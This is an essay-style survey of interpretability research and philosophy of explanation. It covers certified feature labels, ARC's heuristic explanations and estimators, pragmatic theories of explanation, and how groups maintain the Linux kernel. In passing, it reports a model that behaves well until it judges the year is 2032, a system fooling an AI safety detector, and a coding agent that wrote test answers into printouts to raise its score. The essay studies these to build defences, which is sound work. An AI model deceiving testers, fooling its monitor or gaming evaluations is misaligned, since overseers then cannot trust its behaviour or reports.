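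Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the method to language models. Researchers usually read a language model's features from a second network, trained to imitate or reconstruct part of the model with fewer active units, so the accuracy of the feature labels depends on how well that network imitates the model. In one example, a safety reviewer would block a request because its strongest features concern cultivating a pathogen, but would allow a slightly reworded version because its strongest features concern workplace culture. In the worst layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym could change the list of the 20 strongest features so much that, of all the features on the old and new lists, only 27% appeared on both.

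Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far a stand-in for a model can depart from it when someone swaps words for synonyms. The guaranteed match was poor in GPT-2's later layers. Deliberate attacks also found large mismatches there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Taking the proof into account when training the stand-in lowered the proven limit on the mismatch at layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive the swaps. The model itself may be part of the cause, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

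These proofs treat one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff find that carrying the set of possible inputs through successive layers often makes the bounds too loose to be useful, much as Gross and colleagues feared. They propose certifying each layer separately and then linking the results, but the region they could certify at layer 6 was still about five times too small. The method still helps human readers, because a reviewer can use it to detect when the features on the screen may be misleading.

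### Systems that come with proofs

Some researchers want AI safety to rest mainly on proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that only AI systems that provably meet human requirements can be safely controlled. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that others can check. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, the specification would give the safe range, and the proof would show that the pump keeps blood sugar within that range.

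One objection is the effort required. Gross and colleagues note that people have formally verified very few large pieces of software, and none comparable to a large transformer. Their examples are a compiler and the core of an operating system, both of which people wrote to be understood. Another objection is that the proof applies to the world model, not the world. Insulin is a favourable case because doctors can measure its effects. Nobody has a mathematical description of how a chatbot's advice changes what millions of people do, and even with one, a specification gap could remain.

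Tegmark and Omohundro argue that AI systems can do most of the work of producing proofs. A proof may be very hard to find and still easy to check, so people could accept one from a system they do not trust. In a small step toward this, Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to translate their own proofs into Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. But structureless errors may mean that no short proof exists, in which case no amount of searching will find one.

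Tegmark and Omohundro also propose having AI systems extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. This is plausible for modular addition, where the clock algorithm fits in a few lines. For a language model, it requires most of what the network has learned to have a compact form, which nobody has shown. The objection about the world model also applies to the rewritten code. The programme therefore looks most promising for narrow systems in settings that people can already describe mathematically, such as the pump.

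## Explanations written for an algorithm instead of a person

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group that supported Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs, holds that nobody needs to understand an explanation of a network as long as an algorithm can use it. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal object that could be as large as the network and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC calls its goal "full, algorithmic understanding" and contrasts it with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research aims for. It expects networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for a person to understand in full.

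Jacob Hilton of ARC concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for something written for an algorithm instead of a person. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes it as an explanation only in the sense that an algorithm can deduce estimates from it.

According to ARC's earlier essay *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, finding an explanation that people can understand is likely to be much harder than finding any explanation at all. An explanation of GPT-3 made up of 175 billion numbers would be useless to a human reader. But training GPT-3 already involves searching for 175 billion weights, so a program might be able to search for an explanation of the same size alongside the training.

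ARC wants explanations mainly so that it can know how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, including in situations that testers fail to produce. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with later dates, but a capable model might spot inconsistencies in them and keep behaving well. An algorithm that examined the weights might still find the part of the network that checks the year.

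### Assuming no structure by default

Proofs about networks have to allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way, because it is hard to prove that the errors have no hidden pattern. Similarly, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but anyone who treats the digits as random will guess a tenth. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes making this kind of guess about networks. A heuristic explanation assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and gives a best guess on that basis. The guess changes if someone later points out more structure.

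A small circuit outputs TRUE if (A and B) and (B and C) are both true, where A, B and C are each independently true half the time. If we treat the four letters in the formula as unrelated, we estimate that the output is TRUE one time in 16. Pointing out that B occurs twice raises the estimate to one in 8, which is correct.

A new discovery can overturn an estimate like this but not a proof. ARC hopes to make its conclusions reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. For the network that finds the largest of several numbers, an ARC visitor's heuristic explanation approximated the errors instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs by Gross and colleagues did. Unlike their bounds, however, an estimate may be too high.

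### Surprise accounting

ARC grades heuristic explanations by surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. The unit is the bit, the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin.

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the details of the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be given only the explanation.

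ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Two halves, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, each receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as calling 256 coin tosses correctly, so the surprise is 256 bits.

A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR gate. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each TRUE is now only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

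The arrangement of NOT gates explains a little more. At the 8 places where inputs enter, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other half has none. At the 7 later places, the two halves match. Specifying these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits, and they make the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between corresponding signals is −1 at the inputs. If the AND and OR gates are otherwise random, the correlation shrinks by half with each of the three layers of gates and is −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

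Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Specifying this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair. "A and B" is false exactly when "not A or not B" is true, so one half always computes the opposite of the other. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
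|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | about 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | about 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The designer of the circuit chose one half at random and made the other half a negated copy of it, so there should be no further pattern to find. The last explanation is also a proof, but a good heuristic explanation doesn't have to be one. If a circuit scrambled its inputs like a cryptographic function, the best available explanation might treat its output as random.

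A program could compute these totals for explanations that nobody understands and keep the one with the lowest total, but finding that explanation may be difficult. The pattern of NOT gates was essential to the full explanation but lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so a program that searched for large immediate improvements could easily miss it.

ARC later changed its standard. Hilton says it was always confusing why an explanation needed this property. ARC now judges an explanation by how well it helps an algorithm estimate what a network will do.

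### The matching sampling principle

People usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and taking the mean. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some algorithm can estimate this average at least as well by analyzing the network's structure, if it is given a suitable explanation.

This algorithm, the estimator, receives the network's weights θ, an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights, a context c and a tolerance ε. The context fixes part of the network's input, so it works like a question about the network. The estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, which is 10,000 runs if ε is 0.01. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, must be no larger than the error that sampling would have with that many runs:

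E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

Here G is the estimator's answer, M_θ(c, x) is the network's output, x is the random part of the input, E is an average, and Var measures how much the outputs vary.

ARC added the context because its first version had a loophole. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could be just that number, with no information about the network. A short explanation cannot list the averages for a huge number of possible contexts, so it has to describe structure that helps estimate many of them.

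The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC describes loosely as deducing its answer from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well.

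ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton says its researchers can classify most cases with confidence but cannot yet give a definition that outsiders could apply. People therefore still have to judge whether an estimator is mechanistic, even if only the estimator uses the explanations.

Although the principle only requires matching sampling, ARC expects to do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. An algorithm that takes the three conditions into account can estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. In the example of the year 2032, the conditions might be three neurons that each respond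 to a different detail of a newspaper. The algorithm could then find the danger even if no tester could write an article that activates all three.

The answer depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of the catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

The principle also does not require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. The verifier for networks that combine rearrangements, by contrast, gives a valid bound even when it receives a false explanation. In a more practical version of the principle, a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, in time proportional to the training time. ARC wants accuracy on average over the randomness of training, so its confidence depends on how the explanation was produced. Requiring the estimator to verify explanations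 could multiply its running time by the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

### Beating sampling on random networks

In May 2026, ARC published its strongest result so far. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks had random weights and were untrained. The task was to estimate each network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

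Cumulant propagation describes the activations at each layer of a network by statistics called cumulants, without ever running the network on an input. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants measure how much activations vary and how strongly pairs of them vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how the activations' distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, works out how each layer changes them, and gets the average output from the cumulants of the last layer.

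This is easy for a single unit. If the unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. But the output no longer follows a bell curve, and the next layer mixes it with the outputs of other units, so the calculation becomes an approximation. Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the approximation more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

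They also proved that, at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small errors, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the main experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

In networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the best versions reached the same error as sampling with roughly a tenth to a hundredth as many arithmetic operations, and sometimes fewer. With two hidden layers, they needed about a thousandth as many. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

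The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for ARC's purpose. For this test, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the final step of the four-layer networks so that a unit outputs 1 if its value is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a typical error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it outperformed every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

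These savings are in arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take more time than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

The larger limitation is that the networks are random. Training has put no structure into them, so the estimator needs no explanation. The result supports ARC's assumption that one can estimate well by presuming no structure, but it does not test whether an algorithm can find and use structure that exists. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update an explanation each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones to track.

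Evidence from small trained language models is less favourable. Hilton and a colleague tried to estimate how often models with one to four layers would produce a chosen word whose probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their best method that used internal activations did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which deliberately tries inputs likely to produce the word and then corrects for this. Hilton notes that the method used only the last layer and hopes that later methods will use the layers in between.

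### A contest on deeper networks

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC admits that its methods "break down as the depth grows". It organised the contest with the platform AIcrowd to find better methods for random networks. Entrants may use any method, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

The results so far do not support this for deep networks. Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) describes an entry that runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, chosen without using the weights. The entry's score on the public test networks, which adjusts the error for the computation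 used, was 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling's.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. Entries close on 17 October 2026. A win for such a method would show progress at that width and depth but would not overturn the result for narrower, deeper networks.

ARC is willing to leave the explanation of each network to a machine, but the contest shows that it still wants to understand why the estimator works. Besides the prizes for the best scores, there are prizes for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* states that ARC is less interested in code that a language model has optimised and that people cannot follow.

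### Whether anyone can find the explanations

ARC named the search for explanations as the most likely main technical risk in its plan. David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the search will probably fail. One of his objections concerns facts that a network picks up from its training text. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually occur together. Nothing inside the network explains why they do, so an explanation has to take some facts about the data as given. But if it may take any regularity as given, it might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it. ARC needs that fact explained, because the model might be behaving well only to deceive its testers.

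Matolcsi also worries that the search will use its compute on the wrong things. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. If the search is rewarded for connecting the two facts, it could run out of compute rediscovering Newton's physics before it reaches the part of the network that produces a deceptive plan.

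ARC researchers replied in 2026 that they now plan to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to take only facts about outside data as given. For example, if one chess program plays another, the effect of losing a queen follows from the rules and the two programs, so an estimator should be able to predict it more accurately than playing a number of games would. They would prefer the simplest facts about outside data, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The fact "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so they expect the search to break it down into simpler facts.

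They also no longer plan to divide the search effort between separate questions. They hope that one explanation, about as large as the network, will help answer typical questions about the network, and that the estimator will work out unimportant details using its own computing time. They acknowledge that this makes the plan more ambitious, and they still have to decide which facts about the data to include.

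Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan will work at close to zero, and recalls that his colleagues usually put it at 10% to 20%. The reply answers his objections in principle, but ARC has not yet shown that it works on a trained network. The reply does make the plan easier to test, because if ARC fails to explain networks that learn a board game with fully specified rules, it cannot blame the failure on unexplained facts about the outside world.

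### Fooling the detector

ARC needs a program that recognises catastrophes in order to estimate how often a system would cause one. It imagines a detector made of many copies of a language model, which together investigate each output for signs of danger. Developers would search for situations in which the detector reports catastrophes and train the system to avoid them. But a system smarter than the detector might produce a harmful output that the detector passes as safe. Any scheme in which one AI judges another has this weakness. Even an accurate estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would then give false assurance.

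ARC's planned solution again depends on explanations. An algorithm would use an explanation of why the detector normally reports that all is well, and would flag any case where it does so for an unusual reason. Suppose a camera shows a smiling face. Usually a person is standing in front of it, but someone could also have tampered with the camera to show the same picture. ARC wants explanations specific enough to tell these cases apart. Developers would then train the system to avoid both the catastrophes that the detector recognises and reports of safety with unusual causes.

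The plan assumes a detector that the system can fool only by deliberately trying to, and ARC says many details are missing. One difficulty is that an unusual reason may be harmless. If the person in front of the camera is wearing a mask of a smiling face, the algorithm would have to determine whether that counts as tampering.

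## The view that an explanation is good only for a given audience

On the audience-relative view, whether something explains depends on who asks, what they know and what they want to do. An explanation can therefore suit one audience and be useless to another. ARC's explanations, for example, are meant for an algorithm that estimates what a network will do, and wouldn't help someone whose bank has refused them a loan. Philosophers developed the view for human audiences, in what are called pragmatic theories of explanation, and some machine learning researchers have since extended it to programs.

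### What a why-question leaves unsaid

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, begins with a story about a tower. A guest on a terrace in France asks why the tower's shadow has to be so long. His host replies that he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette, making it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year, and that the height determines the length of the shadow. That night a maid gives the guest a different account. She says the host had killed a servant he loved and vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. The host explains the shadow by the tower's height, but in the maid's account the shadow seems to explain the height.

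For Van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the words of the question rarely settle what someone is asking. He represents the question as

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the topic, the fact the asker wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set containing the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the asker wants. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple, "Eve offered him an apple" explains why he ate that and not a pear, but we need his motives to explain why he didn't refuse it. The relevance relation can also vary. Someone who asks "Why does the blood circulate?" may want a cause (the heart pumps it) or a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

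An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It implies that P and A are true and that the other members of X are false. In Van Fraassen's view, "because" adds only that A is relevant in this context.

Suppose a clerk at a bank mistakenly records a woman's monthly income as 2,400 instead of 4,200, and the bank's network then refuses her loan application. An engineer, a regulator and the woman all ask why the network refused it.

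| Who asks | Contrast | What counts as relevant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Last month's version of the network approved the same data | Changes inside the network | Retraining strengthened a feature that responds to low income, and it now outweighs her good repayment record |
| Regulator | The network approved a man with the same savings who asked for the same amount | Grounds on which the law lets a bank treat applicants differently | His recorded income is higher |
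| Applicant | The network could have approved her | Facts she can dispute or change | The bank has recorded her income as 2,400, and the network would have approved her at 4,200 |

All three answers can be true at once. The engineer's answer gives the applicant nothing to dispute, and the regulator's answer could close an inquiry without anyone noticing the typing error. The engineer's question would not occur to the applicant, who has never heard of last month's version. Van Fraassen allows for this by saying that a question arises only if the asker's background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false.

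The audience does not decide everything. Van Fraassen also evaluates an answer by how likely it is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. He describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to explain why it rejected Janet. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex no longer affects the probability that the university rejected her. A regulator who suspects that the bank's network discriminates would have to run the same kind of check, and the result would not depend on what the regulator hoped to find.

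### When anything explains anything

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon criticized van Fraassen's theory in 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they denied that the tower story reverses the direction of explanation, because the tower's height is explained by the host's wish for a long shadow rather than by the shadow itself.

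They also objected that the theory does not restrict the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. As the Encyclopedia notes, Van Fraassen could reply that accepted science rules this relation out. But then accepted science, much more than the theory of questions, would determine what counts as an explanation. Kitcher and Salmon argued that any constraint strong enough to avoid "anything goes" would commit Van Fraassen to the view, which he rejects, that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe.

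The audience-relative view has a modest version and a strong one. On the modest version, the audience determines the question, but whether an answer is correct depends on the facts. The Encyclopedia points out that Salmon and other traditional theorists already accepted that audiences matter in this way. On the strong version, the audience also helps determine whether an answer counts as an explanation. The modest version is enough to account for the loan example, since an engineer could check all three answers against the same network and records.

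### Explaining as something people do

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) starts from the act of explaining. On his account, a speaker explains something only if they intend their words to make it understandable, by letting the audience know that the words correctly answer a question about it. Taken literally, this would exclude explanations written for a program unless the program can understand them.

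Bradford Skow objects in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)* that a theory of explanation only has to specify what it takes to answer a why-question, not what it takes to make an audience understand. This seems right for the loan example. If the engineer gives the applicant a correct account of the strengthened feature and she cannot follow it, he has still answered the question he set out to answer, though he has not helped her.

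Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) brought this literature to AI researchers, who Miller thought were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He reviewed more than 250 publications, many from philosophy and psychology, and found that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and that they pick one or two causes out of many. They also adjust their explanations to what they think the listener believes. In one of Miller's examples, a system explains why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle by pointing out that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. It doesn't need to mention features the two animals share.

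This matters for large networks because a contrastive question may have a short answer even when a full account of the network would be enormous. But someone has to choose what to leave out, and the listener may not be able to tell whether they chose well. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that explaining something in ordinary conversation suggests the listener didn't already understand it, so unnecessary detail can mislead as well as bore. They also cite experiments by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo showing that a learner's goals affect which explanations count as good.

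### Who needs to understand an AI system

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). In the bank example, the creators build the network, an operator enters the application, and an executor makes the decision using the network's output. The applicant is the decision-subject, the customers whose past loans trained the network are data-subjects, and an auditor is an examiner. Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) matches such roles to kinds of question. Creators who want to repair a system need to know how it works and where in the network to intervene, while people affected by a decision are more likely to ask why the system made it.

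Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic interpretability mainly aims to produce insights for researchers and developers, and does not directly target end-users or the public. They also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, depending on what they want to find out. Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide up a network likewise depends on whether someone wants to control its outputs or detect deception.

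Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purposes and concepts. They add that values affect even the choice of how to measure precision. An average error might suit a scientist, while a safety engineer may care about the single worst case. The choice of method also depends on the interpreter's theories. Researchers often look for features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few patterns at a time. Anyone who uses this method has assumed, before seeing any results, that few features are active at once and that they combine by addition.

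Even if an explanation is good only for a given audience, a false explanation is not acceptable. Andrés Páez goes further in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), proposing that the field aim for understanding and relax the requirement that explanations be true, which he thinks is impossible to satisfy for many machine learning models. His proposal has some merit, since the clock account of modular addition is an approximation. But a reader needs to know how far the approximation departs from the network, and an account can feel illuminating without showing this. De Regt's criterion of intelligibility, which also depends on the abilities of particular scientists, doesn't show it either.

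Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, require an interpretation both to reflect the system's internal logic faithfully and to be useful to specified people for a specified task. They also point out a danger in tailoring explanations. In a report on a network, the word "bias" may mean a systematically inaccurate estimate to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator. Both might find the report clear but understand the problem differently. Explanations for different audiences therefore still need some shared language, at least when those audiences have to make a decision together.

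### Programs as an audience

If an explanation is always for someone, that someone could be a program. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, define interpretability relative to a target model, which may be a person, a simple statistical model or something with superhuman abilities. A procedure is δ-interpretable if it gives the target model M_T some information I such that

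e(M_T(I)) ≤ δ · e(M_T).

Here e(M_T) is the target's expected error on a task without the information, and e(M_T(I)) is its error with the information. The smaller δ is, the more the information helps. If δ is 1, the procedure need not help.

In their main example, the task is to predict people's medical costs from insurance claims. A complex model uses 264 groups of diagnoses, and the target is a linear model with only 32 broader ones. The target's average error is 103.64% of the average cost. Adding 19 of the finer groups, chosen by a selection procedure, reduces the target's error to 95.83%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a δ of 0.925.

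The same formula applies when the target is a person. Dhurandhar and colleagues showed an engineer at a chip factory a list of at most four rules learned from production data. The engineer found and fixed a problem with some gas flows, and the share of unacceptable wafers fell from 20% to 19%, so δ is 0.95.

The definition also requires the target to be able to use the information. A linear model only adds up the effects of separate factors, so it could not use the fact that two diagnoses are costly only when they occur together. This requirement is a formal counterpart to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that explanations depend on the interpreter's concepts.

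But the formula measures whether the target gets better at the task, not whether it learns anything about the network. Dhurandhar and colleagues explicitly allow the procedure to be an oracle with no access to a complex model, so extra training examples could count as an interpretation. They also mention a network that detected malicious software mainly from missing or badly written comments in the code. This discovery is valuable partly as a warning, because attackers could learn to write better comments. A target that copied the trick might score well on past attacks, and δ would not reflect the warning.

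### Tools that language models can read

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) measures whether a language model can work out how a statistical model behaves by reading a printed description of it, which is closer to measuring an explanation. The statistical models predict a number from a table of data, and the paper does not examine the insides of language models.

For one test, they generated data from the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise and fitted a linear model, whose printout was the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. They then gave a language model only this printout and a question, such as what the fitted model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the correct answer is 5.97). Other questions were about which inputs matter, or which input would produce a given output. The agent interpretability score is the share of questions that the language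 model answers correctly.

An AI coding agent repeatedly rewrote the program that builds and prints the statistical model, trying to raise both this score and the model's predictive accuracy. It could use 65 datasets and 43 of the 200 tests. Singh and colleagues kept the other 157 tests for a final check.

Nine runs produced 467 new models, which were ranked with 16 existing ones by prediction error on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The most accurate existing model, TabPFN, had a rank of 0.16 but an interpretability score of only 0.17. Ordinary linear regression had the best interpretability score of the existing models, 0.69, but predicted much less accurately. One of the new models had a rank of 0.19 and an interpretability score of 0.71.

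The new tools also helped AI agents to analyse data. Another language model graded the agents' work on 13 research questions against analyses by human experts. Each agent's average score rose by between 7.9% and 72.5%. Telling the agents to use existing packages of interpretable models made little difference, so the gains did not come just from being told to use a package.

Two findings show that an explanation can suit its audience without being a good account of the model. Some of the new models did well on the 43 known tests but much worse on the others, often because the coding agent had written the answers to the known questions into the printout. In some of the best models, the printout simplifies the model that makes the predictions. One prints a straight-line effect for each input but predicts with a more complicated curve. The simplified printout is easier to use, but a reader who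 relies on it will be wrong about the model wherever the curve differs from the line.

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can understand. The printouts were short, with few terms and shallow decision trees, much like those researchers have long recommended for people. They may have been this simple partly because the usual test reader was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A stronger model might do well with printouts that no person could use.

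### Could a network explain itself?

If programs count as an audience, this view may become trivial. A computer can read a network's weights and reproduce everything the network does, so the weights would seem to be a perfect explanation of the network for the computer. Dhurandhar and colleagues require a measured gain to avoid a similar problem, which is that anything could otherwise count as an explanation of anything else. Kitcher and Salmon made the same objection to Van Fraassen's theory.

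The requirement deals with the simplest case, in which the target is the network itself. Giving the network a copy of its own weights doesn't reduce its error, so δ is 1. But a measured gain alone does not answer the objection. If the target is a program that can run any network, and its task is to predict this one's answers, it can only guess until it is given the weights. It then makes no errors, so δ is 0, the best possible value.

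It helps to limit how much the audience may compute. Suppose the program has to predict each of the modular addition network's answers in at most 10,000 arithmetic steps. Running the network takes more than 200,000 multiplications, so having the weights doesn't help, and the program is still wrong 112 times out of 113. The clock account requires five cosines for each of the 113 candidate answers. With a table of cosines, this takes a few thousand steps, and the error falls almost to zero. Compact proofs and ARC's estimator use limits on computation in a similar way.

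This still leaves a problem, because the program would do just as well if told only that the network adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary. That rule predicts the answers but doesn't describe how the network finds them. To distinguish the two explanations, the test must include questions about what happens inside the network when someone changes it. Suppose a researcher deletes every frequency except the one that moves the hand 14 marks per unit. The program can predict from the clock account, but not from the addition rule alone, that the network will now barely distinguish the right answer from one that is wrong by 8.

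## Understanding shared among many people, as in large software systems

A group of people might understand a very large neural network even if no single member understood all of it, as long as someone understood each part and the group could combine what its members knew. This is a middle position between requiring one person to understand everything and giving up on human comprehension. The best evidence for it comes from large computer programs, which people already maintain this way.

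The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and Android phones, has over 43 million lines of code in version 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Someone reading one line per second without stopping would need about 16 months to read it all, and the code would change during that time. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes in that version by a record 2,141 developers, including 333 first-time contributors.

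The Linux kernel's developers divide it into subsystems and list the people responsible for each in a file called MAINTAINERS. Under the kernel's documented rules, the maintainers of a driver (the code that operates one kind of device) must review every change that touches only their driver, however trivial. Automated tests catch some errors that reviewers miss. Someone who writes a network driver can ignore how the kernel stores files, because the driver and the file-storage code communicate with the rest of the kernel only through agreed interfaces. Some of these interfaces change, but whoever changes one is expected to repair the code that depends on it.

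The records are imperfect. LWN, a news site about Linux, compared the MAINTAINERS file with real activity and found a network driver whose listed maintainer had last been active in November 2019, although 258 later changes had touched the driver's listed files. But most subsystems had a maintainer who was at least trying to look after the code, according to an assessment quoted in *Interesting look at meta-maintenance and the Linux Kernel*.

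### Programs that die when their programmers leave

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought code and documents could never hold all of this understanding. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people have a theory of an activity if they can explain it, justify it and answer questions about it, as well as do it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is, and can see how best to change the program to meet a new need.

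Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B had the full code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and advice from group A. Yet in several major cases, it proposed patches that ignored what the design already offered and would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but all kinds of additions had made it useless.

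Naur argues that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. New programmers can learn the theory by working alongside people who have it. Naur calls rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and would prefer that a new team discard the code and start again.

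Naur's evidence is a few cases he had seen or heard about first-hand, and "impossible" seems too strong. He also says that a theory rebuilt by a new team may differ from the original and fail to match the code in places, which implies that people can rebuild some theory.

A trained network was never alive in Naur's sense, because no team ever had a theory of how it works. Researchers have to build one from the weights alone. Nanda and colleagues did this for a network trained on modular addition, and because there was no original theory to recover, their account only had to be faithful to the network. Naur's doubts about documents still apply once a team has worked out part of a large network, because the team's report may be accurate without giving its successors the same understanding.

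### What a group can know

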